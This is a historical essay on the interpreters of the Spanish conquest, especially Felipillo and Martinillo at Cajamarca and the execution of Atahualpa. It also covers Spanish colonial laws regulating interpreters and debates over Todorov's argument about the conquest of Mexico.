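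Atahualpa could have learned the number of guns from the messenger, who had twice visited Pizarro's camp, or from a spy. Diego de Trujillo, one of Pizarro's soldiers, remembered an Inca nobleman who had visited the Spaniards on the coast in Tallán dress. Hernando Pizarro had hit him on the head without realising who he was, and the man recognised him at Atahualpa's quarters outside Cajamarca. Atahualpa therefore had trained observers and a correct count of the guns. Like the Maya whom Melchorejo advised, his people knew how few the Spaniards were and had never fought cavalry.

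### Did Pizarro copy Cortés?

Pizarro prepared his interpreters far more deliberately than Cortés had. He took them years in advance, and they could translate directly between Spanish and the language of Inca government, while Cortés found Aguilar because a ship leaked and learned of Malintzin's Nahuatl by chance. But Pizarro had no one like Malintzin, who interpreted in her native language and could advise Cortés on how lords behaved. He also reached Cajamarca without an army of allies like the Tlaxcalans. His informants hated Atahualpa, but Atahualpa had just won his war and was only days away. One curaca on the road had gone to Cajamarca with three hundred warriors.

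Pizarro had ample opportunity to learn from Cortés. The two were distantly related, and both were in Spain in 1529. Pizarro could not read, but Cortés's letters had been in print for years, and others could have told him about the capture of Moctezuma. None of this proves that he learned from Cortés. Plötz compares Felipillo with Malintzin without suggesting that Pizarro had her in mind. Xerez, in his preface, compares the conquerors with the Jews, the Greeks and the Romans but does not mention Cortés.

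Pizarro could have learned the same methods in the Caribbean and Panama, where he had spent most of his career. Spaniards had been kidnapping interpreters there since Columbus. He had also seized rulers before, taking the lord of Coaque, on the Ecuadorian coast, in 1531 and then the chief of Puná, months before he saw Atahualpa.

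## Translation at Cajamarca and the case against Atahualpa

Pizarro reached Cajamarca on the afternoon of 15 November 1532. Atahualpa was camped outside the town with more than thirty thousand men, by Xerez's estimate. Pizarro sent Hernando de Soto with twenty horsemen to invite Atahualpa to a meeting, then worried about Soto and sent his brother Hernando after him with twenty more.

Soto left his men at the river and rode on with an interpreter. Atahualpa sat on a low stool with his eyes on the ground, and one of his nobles answered for him. In Gómara's version, which Plötz quotes, Atahualpa spoke to an attendant, who spoke to Felipillo, who spoke to Soto. Speaking through an attendant marked Atahualpa's rank and was not needed for translation, since the attendant and Felipillo were both speaking Quechua.

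When Hernando Pizarro arrived, Atahualpa looked up and spoke to him directly. He said that Maizavilca, the curaca of Poechos, had told him that the Spaniards put lords in chains. Maizavilca had sent an iron collar as proof and claimed to have killed three Christians and a horse. Hernando called Maizavilca a scoundrel. If the interpreter was Martinillo, he was translating an insult to his uncle. Atahualpa then asked for help against a disobedient lord. Hernando answered that ten Christians on horseback would be enough, and Atahualpa laughed and called for drink. The replies fit what was said before them, so the interpreter was conveying practical subjects like these well enough for the two men to understand each other.

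### The ambush

Pizarro made his plans before anyone preached to Atahualpa. According to Xerez, a messenger came the morning after the Spaniards visited Atahualpa to say that he would bring armed men, because his visitors had been armed. Pizarro replied that he might come however he pleased and would find a friend and brother. While Atahualpa's people crossed the plain, the Spaniards armed in secret. Pizarro hid the cavalry around the square, had the guns pointed at the plain, and picked twenty men to help him take Atahualpa alive. Capturing Atahualpa was part of the plan from the start, although Xerez presents the preparations as a precaution against treachery.

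Near sunset Atahualpa was still outside the town, so Pizarro sent a Spaniard to invite him in by signs. Atahualpa came in on a litter, behind men who swept the road, and found the square empty. Pedro Pizarro, a young relative of the commander, writes that Atahualpa asked where the Christians were, and that his captains told him they were hiding because they were afraid.

### Valverde and the book

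Vicente de Valverde, a Dominican friar, walked out to Atahualpa's litter with a cross, a book and an interpreter. In Xerez's account, he briefly told Atahualpa that he was a priest who taught the things of God, that his teaching was in the book, and that God wanted Atahualpa to be the Christians' friend. He asked Atahualpa to go and speak to the governor, who was waiting.

Atahualpa asked to see the book and could not open it. When Valverde reached out to help, Atahualpa struck his arm. Atahualpa then opened the book himself, looked at the writing without surprise, and threw it five or six paces away. He answered that on the road the Spaniards had mistreated his lords and taken cloth from his storehouses, and that he would not move until they brought it all back. Valverde replied that some Indians had taken the cloth without the governor's knowledge.

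Valverde went back and told Pizarro what had happened. In another early account, by a man who took part in the attack, Valverde asked why Pizarro was still negotiating with "this proud dog" and absolved him in advance. Pizarro pushed through the crowd and took hold of Atahualpa's arm, the guns fired, and the horsemen charged. Xerez admits that no Indian raised a weapon against a Spaniard.

Xerez does not name the interpreter in the square. According to Plötz, Miguel de Estete, who was with the expedition, names "Martín lengua", while the other chroniclers mention only Felipillo in this scene. Xerez's Victorian editor also identified the interpreter as Martinillo. Cieza de León, Garcilaso de la Vega and Guaman Poma all name Felipillo, but none of them was there. The evidence for Martinillo is therefore at least as good, and much of the writing about Felipillo's failure in the square may concern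 the wrong man.

Guaman Poma drew the scene about eighty years later in his *Nueva corónica y buen gobierno*. Atahualpa sits on his throne with the Spaniards kneeling before him, and the interpreter is labelled "Felipe, yndio lengua". Diego de Almagro kneels beside Pizarro, although Almagro did not reach Cajamarca until April 1533. In the accompanying text, Atahualpa accepts that the visitors have come from a great lord but says he does not need such a friendship because he is a great lord too.

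The book also changes from one writer to the next. Some call it a Bible, while Cieza calls it a breviary, the book of daily prayers a friar would carry. Coca Vargas notes that scholars have not settled whether it was a Bible, a breviary or the Requerimiento. The University of Stirling's *The Christian Book Episode* considers a Bible improbable, because the Church did not encourage its circulation, and suggests that someone may have invented the whole episode to show the emperor that the Indians needed conquering. The story did serve that purpose. In Xerez's book, for example, Pizarro tells his prisoner that God has humbled him partly for throwing down the Scriptures. But the story seems more likely to have been embellished than invented, because Hernando Pizarro told it too, and the first accounts appeared within two years, when many of the men who had been there could have contradicted them.

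Atahualpa's reply became more theological as the story was retold. Lüsebrink (2021), in *Intercultural Communication and Cultural Transfers in the Colonial Context*, compares the versions. In Agustín de Zárate's history, Atahualpa asks for proof, leafs through the book and complains that it says nothing to him. Girolamo Benzoni, a Milanese who travelled in Peru in the following decades, has him say that the pope must be a great fool to give away other people's property and that he prefers the sun, which never died, to Christ, who did.

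If Atahualpa really said that, he had understood the Requerimiento perfectly. But Martín Fernández de Enciso had already published a very similar answer in 1519, from lords on the coast of present-day Colombia who said that the pope must have been drunk. Xerez's plainer reply about stolen cloth is easier to believe, because Atahualpa's people had kept him informed about the Spaniards on the road, and he had reason to be angry about his storehouses before he heard any sermon.

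### How three and one became four

Garcilaso gives Valverde a much longer speech, which he took from the lost papers of the Jesuit Blas Valera. Like the Requerimiento, the speech begins with doctrine and ends with a threat of war.

The first half includes the doctrine of the Trinity. Christians believe that there is one God, and that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are three persons, each of whom is that one God. The two numbers count different things, gods and persons, so they are not meant to be added. Spanish preachers shortened the doctrine to "three and one", which makes sense to a listener who already knows it and can supply the missing nouns.

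Felipillo could not accurately translate the doctrine of the Trinity. According to Garcilaso, he had been baptized but not instructed, and did not know the creed. Quechua had no word for the Trinity, and none for "person" in the sense the doctrine needs. That left him with "three and one", and Spanish also uses "and" to add numbers, as in *treinta y uno* (thirty-one). In Garcilaso's account, he therefore added them and told Atahualpa that God was three and one, which makes four.

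Felipillo mistranslated the doctrine of original sin in much the same way. Valverde said that all mankind had sinned in Adam, meaning that everyone shares the first man's guilt, but Felipillo said that all mankind had heaped their sins upon Adam. He translated the second half of the speech better because he knew about armies and weapons. Even so, he praised the emperor so highly that the listeners thought the emperor was greater than anyone in heaven.

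In Garcilaso's version, Atahualpa reasoned sensibly from the mistranslation as he heard it. He counted five beings whom the Spaniards honoured and asked whether they were all gods, because in that case the Spaniards had more gods than the Incas. He also suspected the interpreter. He answered in short pieces and in the Quechua of the northern provinces, which Felipillo knew better than that of Cuzco, and said he wished he had a wiser and more faithful interpreter.

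Garcilaso cannot have had good evidence for the interpreter's exact words, because nobody on the Spanish side knew enough Quechua to notice the mistake. He cites quipus, or knotted cords, kept at Cajamarca, but the Incas used these mainly for accounts and administration, and it is hard to see how one could record a mistranslated sentence. Coca Vargas also observes that Garcilaso makes the interpreter fail at the moments that best display Garcilaso's own command of Spanish and Quechua.

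His argument about the language is stronger because it doesn't depend on what Felipillo said. Garcilaso points out that in his own day, long after the conquest, priests who had studied Quechua for years still found Christian doctrine hard to express in it and had to coin words. He therefore blames neither Valverde nor Felipillo. He also denies that Atahualpa threw the book. He says the friar dropped it himself when the crowd began to shout, then ran back to tell the Spaniards not to hurt anyone. No eyewitness supports this version, which again blames no one for the disaster.

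In 1533, after Atahualpa's death, Pizarro installed one of Atahualpa's brothers as ruler. Pizarro himself then preached to about fifty lords through an interpreter, telling them that Father, Son and Holy Ghost were three distinct persons in one true God, and that God's vicars had given their lands to the emperor. Pedro Sancho, a secretary to Pizarro, records the result with satisfaction in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (1917). When Pizarro asked the lords whether they had understood, they said yes, probably meaning the part about obedience, and added that since he had given them a ruler they would do whatever he commanded.

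### Did Atahualpa understand?

Cieza, by contrast, says of Atahualpa that "through the interpreter he understood everything very well", in a passage that Lüsebrink quotes. In Cieza's account, Atahualpa listened to Valverde with some mockery, leafed through the breviary, and threw it because the number of pages annoyed him and he did not know what the book was. Cieza blames the friar, who he thinks should have explained it differently. Atahualpa then demanded the return of everything the Spaniards had stolen, including gold, silver, cloth, men and women.

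Garcilaso and Cieza disagree more about what the interpreter had to translate than about his ability. In Cieza's account, Valverde says only that he is a priest who teaches God's law and wants peace. A young man who had lived with Spaniards for years could have put that into Quechua. In Garcilaso's, Valverde gives a long lecture on theology, including the Trinity, which nobody could have translated on the spot. Xerez, who was at Cajamarca, also reports a short speech. If he and Cieza are right, Valverde may never have mentioned the Trinity in the square.

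Plötz describes a third possibility. Felipillo seems to have seen that the sermon was getting nowhere and recast it in Inca terms. He said that the friar and Pizarro were sons of the sun, that the sun had sent them and Atahualpa must therefore obey, and that the book contained the "painting" of this religion. This was a fabrication, but it gave the demand a meaning that an Inca could grasp. It was also a poor argument to use on Atahualpa, who considered himself the son of the sun.

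A better interpreter would not have prevented Atahualpa's capture that evening. Valverde was asking him to go to Pizarro, who was waiting with twenty armed men to seize him. Even if Atahualpa had understood every word, agreeing would have delivered him to Pizarro, though fewer of his people might have died, and refusing would have given the Spaniards the same excuse to attack.

The interpreters were in no position to warn Atahualpa, even if they wished to. His own people had misled him in his own language. According to Xerez, Atahualpa said after his capture that his captains had told him to think lightly of the Spaniards, and that Maizavilca had lied.

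### The army that did not come

Atahualpa offered to fill a room with gold for his release, and his subjects began to carry it to Cajamarca. The Spaniards had very few men and kept hearing that an army was gathering to free him. When Pizarro told him about one of these reports, Atahualpa answered that nobody in the land would move without his permission. He said that if his warriors came, Pizarro could be sure Atahualpa had sent them and could do as he pleased with him. Atahualpa meant this to reassure Pizarro, but it made any hostile movement in Peru a reason to kill him.

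In January 1533 Pizarro sent Hernando to Huamachuco, three days away, to check an early report of soldiers there. Some of the leading men, whom the Spaniards had bribed, said that Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima was only seven leagues off, at Andamarca, with 20,000 men who were coming to kill the Christians and free their lord. One of them claimed to have dined with him the day before. Hernando had another man taken aside, who told the same story. Hernando heard it again at the next village. At Andamarca he found neither the general nor an army. Chalcuchima was in Jauja, much farther south. Separate questioning, the method Cortés had relied on in Tlaxcala, had produced three matching but false accounts.

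By June the danger looked greater and Atahualpa was less useful. The Spaniards had melted down the treasure and shared it out, and Hernando, whom Plötz describes as an opponent of the execution, had left for Spain with the king's fifth. Almagro had arrived in April with reinforcements, and Pizarro wanted to march south. According to Sancho, Pizarro had a notary proclaim, to the sound of trumpets, that Atahualpa had met his obligation to pay the ransom but would stay a prisoner until more Spaniards came, for the security of the land. An interpreter explained this to Atahualpa.

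Sancho then describes a plot in which Atahualpa had supposedly ordered troops from Quito to attack Cajamarca by night from five directions and set fire to the Spaniards' quarters. Sancho reports fifty thousand men, as well as many "Caribs," whom Spaniards thought of as cannibals. They had split into three or four groups because they could not find enough food in one place, and were cutting green maize and drying it to eat. He insists that many lords had confessed all this voluntarily, without fear of torture or threats, which suggests that someone had said otherwise.

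Pizarro called together the royal officials, his captains, Valverde and a man Sancho calls a doctor. They had a written case in front of them. The officials asked for Atahualpa's death, the doctor thought the evidence sufficient, and after much debate the council agreed. Sancho mentions no hearing at which Atahualpa could answer.

He also leaves out the one serious attempt to check the story. According to Oviedo, who collected accounts from men returning from Peru, Pizarro had sent Soto with a few horsemen to look for the army. Soto found no army and met only friendly people on the road. By the time Soto returned, Atahualpa was dead, and Soto told Pizarro he should have sent Atahualpa to the emperor for judgment.

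Pizarro had nothing to lose by waiting for Soto's patrol to return. Atahualpa was under guard, and if an army had appeared he would have been more useful alive, as a hostage. As at Cholula, the Spaniards killed before verifying reports of a plot and a hidden army, but this time they already had a patrol out looking for the army.

### The execution

The Spaniards brought Atahualpa into the square in the late afternoon and tied him to a stake. Valverde told him through an interpreter that God wanted him to die for his sins and would pardon him if he accepted baptism. Sancho says this persuaded Atahualpa to ask for baptism. Because he accepted it, the Spaniards strangled him instead of burning him alive.

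Other witnesses remembered Atahualpa as less serene. In the versions Lüsebrink quotes, he kept asking in Quechua why they were going to kill him, and what he or his sons or his wives had ever done to them. He did not answer Valverde until the executioner approached, and then began to cry out as though agreeing. He did not need an interpreter when, as the horseman Lucas Martínez recalled, he held out his hands to show how small his children were and begged Valverde to ask Pizarro to look after them.

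Sancho adds that the Spaniards buried Atahualpa in the church with great solemnity and that his lords were delighted with the honour. Sancho's American translator, Philip Ainsworth Means, warned that Pizarro had inspired the account to recover Charles V's favour, and that it contains "numerous violations of the truth".

### Felipillo as culprit

Felipillo does not appear in Sancho's account of the condemnation. Later writers accuse him of four different offences. Cieza says that he spread the rumour that warriors were gathering from all parts on Atahualpa's orders. Juan de Betanzos says that he arranged a site near Cajamarca to look as if a great Inca army had just camped there. Guaman Poma says that he misinformed Pizarro and did not pass on Atahualpa's plea for justice and mercy, though Guaman Poma also wrongly says that the Spaniards beheaded Atahualpa. William Prescott, the nineteenth-century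 historian, thought Felipillo had distorted the testimony of the Indian witnesses while translating it. Ríos Castaño quotes Prescott as writing that it "received a very different colouring from that of the original".

Most of these writers say Felipillo's motive was a woman in Atahualpa's household, but their accounts of this also differ. Cieza writes that Felipillo was desperately in love with one of Atahualpa's wives and had no hope of winning her while Atahualpa lived. Guaman Poma makes her the *coya*, the principal wife. Plötz finds that several chroniclers name her as Sancta and that the relationship may have been forced. Atahualpa's son Francisco testified that Felipillo had already slept with one of the wives and lied because he feared for his life. This testimony lay unnoticed in the Seville archives until 1934.

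Lüsebrink calls Francisco's claim implausible and says that no other testimony confirms it, but Cieza and Guaman Poma tell much the same story. Francisco's account is still open to doubt, because he was a small child when his father died and Dominican friars brought him up. Valverde, who had urged the attack and sat on the council, was also a Dominican, so the friars had good reason to teach the boy that an interpreter was responsible for his father's death.

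Felipillo may well have lied. He had the opportunity, since Pizarro could not understand the witnesses without help, and a motive, since an affair with a royal wife would have put him in danger if Atahualpa went free. But Pizarro did not depend on him alone, the way Cortés came to depend on Malintzin. Martinillo and others could interpret, and any of them could have checked Felipillo's translation by repeating a question to a witness. The camp was also full of people who had supported Huáscar or suffered under Atahualpa, and they could have invented an army without Felipillo's help. False reports had been reaching Pizarro since the winter, and Hernando's march to Andamarca had shown him that such reports could not be trusted.

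The Spaniards had their own reasons to want Atahualpa dead. He had paid his ransom, he was dangerous to take along or leave behind, and his enemies would more easily accept a ruler of Pizarro's choosing. The strongest evidence against the Spaniards is that they executed him before Soto returned. If an interpreter had deceived them and they had cared whether he was right, they would have waited.

The story of the lying interpreter also appeared only when it became useful. Atahualpa's alleged plot was the legal ground for executing him, so Sancho needed it to be true, with honest witnesses and an interpreter who drew no attention. Once Spaniards began to see the execution as a disgrace, they needed the plot to be false and someone other than Pizarro to have invented it. Felipillo was dead by then, and nobody important would defend him. He was probably one of several people who encouraged a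 decision that Pizarro and the royal officials were ready to make without him.

### Almagro's interpreter

Felipillo later served Almagro. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had commanded the massacre at Toxcatl, landed in what is now Ecuador with his own army, and Felipillo deserted to him. Almagro took him back after coming to terms with Alvarado, and in 1535 brought him on the expedition to Chile. The chroniclers Betanzos and Alonso Borregán report that the Spaniards executed him there for trying to raise a revolt among the Indians travelling with them. Plötz mentions a recent and much disputed theory that Felipillo had poisoned Atahualpa on Pizarro's orders, which is hard to reconcile with the many descriptions of a public strangling.

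Peruvians remember Felipillo as a tool of the Spaniards, but if the charge in Chile was true, he died for turning against them. Every 21 November, people in a town in the Peruvian Andes act out the capture of Atahualpa, and the player who takes the part of Felipillo stands with the Spaniards while the others insult him. According to Ríos Castaño, a *felipillo* in Peru, Bolivia, Ecuador and Chile is a corrupt politician or one who gives in to foreigners. Opponents of Alejandro Toledo, Peru's president from 2001 to 2006, called him Felipillo Toledo because he had studied in the United States and was friendly with its government. In 2003 Peruvian critics also used the word for Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations.

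Novelists have been a little kinder to Felipillo. The Colombian Eduardo Caballero Calderón has him believe that the Spaniards are the sons of the god Viracocha and have come to restore the empire to Huáscar. In *Angelina Yupanki* (1992), by the Bolivian Néstor Taboada, he is a liar and a lecher who is cut to pieces while calling out the name of the woman he lost to Pizarro. Feminist poets and historians have defended Malintzin, but hardly anyone has defended Felipillo. Martinillo may have been the interpreter standing beside Valverde, but his name has not become an insult as Felipillo's has.

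## Whether the Spaniards understood their opponents better

Spanish commanders acted on each of the nine reports below. They could test some of them within days and others hardly at all.

| Report | Languages in the chain | What the source wanted | Could the Spaniards check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiefs of Cozumel: Spaniards are living in Yucatán | Maya, Spanish | Peace and trade goods | Yes, by sending letters | True; Aguilar joined Cortés |
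| Totonac lords: Moctezuma oppresses us | Totonac, Nahuatl, Maya, Spanish | Protection | Partly, when the tribute collectors arrived | Alliance against the Mexica |
| Cempoalans: Mexica are raiding near Tzinpantzinco | Totonac, Nahuatl, Maya, Spanish | Plunder from a neighbour | Only on reaching the town | False; Cortés stopped the looting |
| Tlaxcalan spies: the army will attack tonight | Nahuatl, Maya, Spanish | To escape punishment | Yes, by separate questioning and by waiting | Probably true; the attack failed |
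| Tlaxcalans and Cholulans: Cholula is planning an ambush | Nahuatl, Maya, Spanish | Revenge, favour or safety | Barely, since every witness used the same interpreters | Massacre; historians still dispute the plot |
| Moctezuma's painted chart of the coast | None needed to read it | Unknown | Yes, by taking soundings | Accurate; the Spaniards found a harbour |
| Captives at Toxcatl: the Mexica will revolt | Nahuatl, Spanish | An end to torture | No | Massacre and war |
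| Men of Huamachuco: Chalcuchima is close, with 20,000 men | Quechua, Spanish | Bribes | Yes, by going to look | False |
| Various lords: an army is coming to free Atahualpa | Quechua, Spanish | In some cases, Atahualpa's death | Yes, but Pizarro did not wait | Execution; Soto found no army |

Frightened or hostile witnesses did more to distort Spanish intelligence than extra languages did, particularly when their stories confirmed what the Spaniards already feared. A short chain of translation did not make a report more reliable. The Totonac lords' complaints came through four languages and were largely true, while a single interpreter translated the stories that led to the killing at Toxcatl.

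Each extra interpreter in the chain still increased the risk of error. Suppose each interpreter translates nine statements out of ten correctly, and one mistake does not make another more likely. A single interpreter will then get both a question and its answer right about 81 per cent of the time. Aguilar and Malintzin, with four translations between them, would do so about 66 per cent of the time, and adding a Totonac interpreter would lower this to 53 per cent. This is only an illustration, and it is too pessimistic for simple subjects, because a speaker who gets a senseless answer asks again. But people rarely ask again when the wrong answer is the one they expected, as when Francisco said "Yes, sir" at Toxcatl and nobody repeated the question.

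### Ways of checking an interpreter

The best way to check an interpreter is to put the same question separately through a second one who knows the same two languages, then compare the answers. Cortés had no such pair when he landed, but he could later have used the page Orteguilla alongside Malintzin, and Pizarro had both Felipillo and Martinillo. Neither commander seems to have tried this. They may have trusted their interpreters or not wanted to offend people they could not replace.

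Separate questioning, which Cortés and Hernando Pizarro preferred, can catch a lying witness, but it doesn't test an interpreter who translates for everybody.

Taking hostages gave informants a reason to tell the truth, at least about things the Spaniards would soon see for themselves. But hostages also had a reason to say whatever kept their captors calm, as Atahualpa did when he promised that no army would move without his orders. Cortés offered rewards as well, if Gómara is right about his bargain with Malintzin.

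Comparing a report with what later happened tests the informant and all the interpreters together, but if the report was false, the comparison does not show which of them was at fault. This check is much less useful for warnings of a plot, because a commander who attacks first, as Cortés did at Cholula, never finds out what the suspects would have done.

### The Crown's rules

The Crown began to regulate interpreters while the conquests were still going on. Its orders survive in the *Recopilación*, a collection of laws for Spanish America. A translation research group in Barcelona has published the section on interpreters online as *Leyes de Indias* (2007). An order of August 1529 forbade interpreters travelling through Indian towns to ask for or accept jewels, clothes or food, on pain of banishment and loss of property.

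A rule dated Valladolid, 12 September 1537, required judges questioning an Indian who knew no Spanish to let that person bring a Christian friend. The friend would listen to the questions and answers and check whether the interpreter was translating faithfully. The rule was issued in the names of Charles V and the empress, who was governing in his absence. The Crown had learned that the courts' interpreters attributed things to Indians that they had not said, or changed what they did say, and that many Indians had lost their cases and suffered serious harm as a result. It hoped the rule would bring out the truth and reassure the Indians that the interpreter had left nothing out.

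The compilers' heading for this law describes the companion as *ladino*, here meaning a Spanish speaker. The order itself specifies only "a Christian friend of his", but a friend who knew no Spanish could hardly have done the job. The order also gives the judge no instructions for cases where the friend and the interpreter disagree.

The rule let speakers check the interpreter's translation of their words, which neither Moctezuma nor Atahualpa had been able to do. By 1537 New Spain had enough bilingual people for this to be practical.

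Later orders suggest that the complaints continued. In 1563 Philip II required interpreters in the high courts to swear that they would translate clearly, "without hiding or adding anything", and favour neither party. He forbade them to accept presents, even food or drink, to hear Indians' cases at home, or to draft petitions for Indians. They earned two *tomines*, small silver coins, for each witness who answered more than twelve questions, and one for each of the others. In 1583 he told judges to honour good interpreters as they deserved and to punish disloyalty severely. According to an undated law in the same title, governors had been appointing their own servants, some of whom didn't know the language. The law required candidates to pass an examination and win the approval of the town council or the Indian community.

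These laws show what the Crown thought could go wrong, but not how often judges obeyed them. In *Justice and interpretation in plurilinguistic societies*, a study of sixteenth-century Yucatán, Cunill finds that interpreters played a decisive part in colonial justice there. Cunill and Glave Testino, who edited a collection on court interpreters from Mexico to the Andes, complain that historians have paid little attention to interpreters other than near-legendary ones like Malintzin and Felipillo.

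### Todorov's argument

The best-known argument that the Spaniards understood their opponents better than their opponents understood them comes from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, who published it in French in 1982. In the Spanish edition, *La conquista de América*, he describes himself as more a moralist than a historian and says the present matters more to him than the past. He wanted to know how people should treat those unlike themselves, and he dedicated the book to a Maya woman whom the Spaniards had thrown to their dogs.

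Todorov begins with Columbus, whom he considers bad at understanding other people. In this account, which Castany Prado (2021) summarises in *Una sinopsis de La conquista de América*, Columbus was sure in advance of what he would find and took everything as confirmation of it. When islanders said "Caniba", he heard a reference to the people of the Great Khan. When they told him that Cuba was an island, he dismissed them as ignorant, and eventually made his sailors sign a statement that it was mainland, threatening to cut out their tongues.

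In Todorov's account, Cortés wanted to understand before he took anything. He looked for an interpreter as soon as he reached Yucatán, and he adjusted to what he learned. *La Conquista de América*, Garduño's review of Todorov's book, gives an early example. When Moctezuma's messengers brought gifts and asked the Spaniards to leave, Cortés accepted the gifts as a welcome and ignored the request. He later worked out how the empire was organised and where it was divided. By presenting himself to its subjects as an enemy of Moctezuma's tyranny, he won allies such as the Tlaxcalans. Todorov therefore asks whether the Spaniards defeated the Aztecs more through signs, meaning communication of every kind, than through weapons and disease.

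In Todorov's account, Moctezuma was weak because the Mexica saw time as a circle and looked to the past and to prophecy to find out what to do. The Spaniards saw time as a line leading to the triumph of Christianity, so they could treat each new event as progress towards it. The Mexica reached two contradictory conclusions about the strangers, that they were inferior because they were foreigners and that they were superior because they were gods. Todorov thinks both ideas discouraged resistance. Moctezuma consulted his gods, imprisoned his priests when he disliked the answers and kept the bad news to himself. Garnizov (2025), in *Tzvetan Todorov and Anthropology*, sums up the contrast as one between a civilisation that communicates with the world and one that communicates with people. Todorov insists that neither kind of communication is better in itself and that human beings need both.

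Todorov does not admire how Cortés used his understanding of the Mexica. Scarano, in *El yo y la alteridad*, quotes Todorov's phrase for it, "understanding-that-kills". Cortés understood the Mexica well enough to use them, but he never regarded them as his equals. Las Casas loved the Indians but knew them less well, because he saw them as ideal Christians. Todorov therefore rejects the idea that people who understand strangers will treat them better.

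Todorov found Malintzin one of the most attractive figures in the book, and later said he had felt he was "rehabilitating" her when he wrote it. Garnizov explains that Todorov sees her as a mediator and an early example of the mixing of cultures. But she doesn't fit his contrast between civilisations, because she had grown up speaking Nahuatl and could adapt, improvise and read other people's intentions at least as well as Cortés. Todorov also notices that the Indians quickly learned the Spaniards' language, while hardly any conquistador learned theirs. Much of the Spanish skill with signs therefore came from a Nahua woman and a few captured boys.

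Montaigne argued in the sixteenth century that the Indians would have won if they had had metal and firearms, and if bearded men and horses had not taken them by surprise. Todorov replies in *The Morality of Conquest* that the Spaniards were also meeting strangers with a different religion and language, yet were not paralysed. He thinks it beyond dispute that the Spaniards adapted faster psychologically. But the surprise was not equal in 1519, because Spaniards had been meeting, trading with and enslaving unfamiliar peoples in the Caribbean for twenty-seven years, while the Mexica had known of Spanish ships for about two.

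### The objections

Todorov's critics accepted that he had asked a good question, but many doubted his evidence. Kirkus Reviews found both originality and "a fair amount of intellectual hocus-pocus" in the book. According to Scarano, Elliott objected that Todorov relied too heavily on the Spaniards having writing. The Mexica recorded information in painted books, the Incas governed a huge empire without a script, and most conquistadors were probably illiterate.

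Garnizov also describes criticisms by Richard Handler and David Carrasco. Handler, an anthropologist, doubted that skill in interpretation could explain "so material an event as war", and pointed out that the Aztecs had been very good at conquering and governing their neighbours. Carrasco, a historian of Mesoamerican religion, thought Todorov had made Cortés "too much a hero", and countered with the view that the conquest was largely a revolt of the empire's subjects.

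Gananath Obeyesekere attacked the idea that the Mexica were poor at manipulating others. He cited Díaz del Castillo's story that they terrified the Spaniards by telling them in detail how they would cook and eat their captives, a threat the Spaniards fully understood. Todorov never replied in print. When Garnizov asked about Obeyesekere's book in the early 1990s, Todorov said that Obeyesekere had read him with prejudice, but admitted that he was not satisfied with his own concepts.

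The claim that Cortés was unusually eager for information is also doubtful. Glantz, in *La Malinche; la lengua en la mano*, notes how often his early letters return to the "secret" of the new lands, and that Velázquez's instructions had told him to find it out. Grijalva had carried interpreters and asked about captive Spaniards the year before Cortés's expedition. Restall argues that Cortés's actions were standard practice for Spaniards in unconquered territory, and that his reputation rests on letters written to win rewards. A reviewer of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* thinks he is "trying too hard" on this point. The reviewer has a case, since Cortés asked what the shouts of "Castilan" at Campeche meant and Grijalva did not. But this difference between two Spanish commanders shows that Cortés was careful and used a common method well, and it is not evidence of a difference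 between two civilisations.

### Did the Mexica take the Spaniards for gods?

The historian Camilla Townsend made the most damaging criticism of Todorov's argument in "Burying the White Gods" (2003). His argument depends on the Mexica having believed, at least for a time, that the Spaniards might be gods, and Townsend finds little evidence that they did. Cortés never claimed in his letters that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Gómara was one of the first to make that claim in print, in 1552.

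The story that Cortés was the returning god Quetzalcoatl is later still. Susan Gillespie studied every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the familiar version did not exist until Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex in the 1560s. Earlier texts contain parts of it, usually about a mortal hero with another name. In the Codex, the Mexica also take Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which conflicts with the idea that Cortés landed in exactly the year of the god's return.

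Townsend also explains why Nahuas might have told such a story about their own parents. Lockhart had noticed that Book 12 reads like two works. The part before the killing at Toxcatl is full of omens and reads like a fable, while the rest is a detailed account of the fighting. The old men whom Sahagún's assistants interviewed could have fought in the war as youths, but they would not have known what Moctezuma said to his advisers. The assistants came from families of nobles and priests, whom people blamed for not having seen the Spaniards coming, and a tale of omens gave those families a defence.

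Nahuas did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks the word could also mean a powerful being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony, and that Nahuas used it partly because they had no other word for people from an unknown place. Her best evidence is a joke that Díaz del Castillo recounts to show how cunning Cortés was. On the way to Tzinpantzinco, Cortés sent ahead an old Basque musketeer called Heredia, who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and had him fire his gun in the woods so that the locals would think a *teule* was coming to kill the Mexica. The joke makes little sense if the Spaniards thought *teule* meant a glorious divinity, but it does show Cortés using a local idea he had only just learned, much as Todorov says he did.

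Part of Todorov's case survives, depending on the version. In Garduño's summary, the prophecy about Quetzalcoatl frightened Moctezuma into inaction, which Townsend's evidence rules out. In Scarano's summary, Moctezuma hesitated because no prophecy covered the Spaniards, and people invented one afterwards. This is closer to the account of Diego Durán, a friar who grew up speaking Nahuatl. His chronicle says that Moctezuma had sages search their books to find out who the strangers were, and that they found nothing. But that would make Moctezuma badly informed, not necessarily paralysed.

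### How the Mexica gathered information

Moctezuma seems to have gathered information energetically. All the sources agree that he had the coast watched after the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517. Messengers reported to him throughout Cortés's march inland. Díaz says that by the time Cortés reached the capital, Moctezuma had heard the Spaniards' sermon secondhand so many times that he asked them not to repeat it.

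Townsend compares this with Cortés's position in the city, where a quarter of a million people could watch the Spaniards and he had one interpreter to tell him what was going on. She also accepts Francis Brooks's argument that Cortés seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, when Narváez landed, rather than in November 1519. Cortés's letter sometimes describes Moctezuma as a prisoner and sometimes as in control, and Andrés de Tapia remembered that nobody could go more than a musket shot from the quarters without permission. If Brooks is right, Cortés spent the winter as a guest who asked questions and collected presents, and his letter exaggerates both his understanding of the city and his control over it.

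Townsend thinks Moctezuma let the Spaniards in because he understood their strength and knew that they won battles on open ground. A battle near the capital with heavy losses, even a victory, would have encouraged every subject people to rebel. Gómara and Díaz both give a version of this reason. It explains his decision better than cowardice does, though it assumes that he clearly understood a kind of war his own armies had not yet fought.

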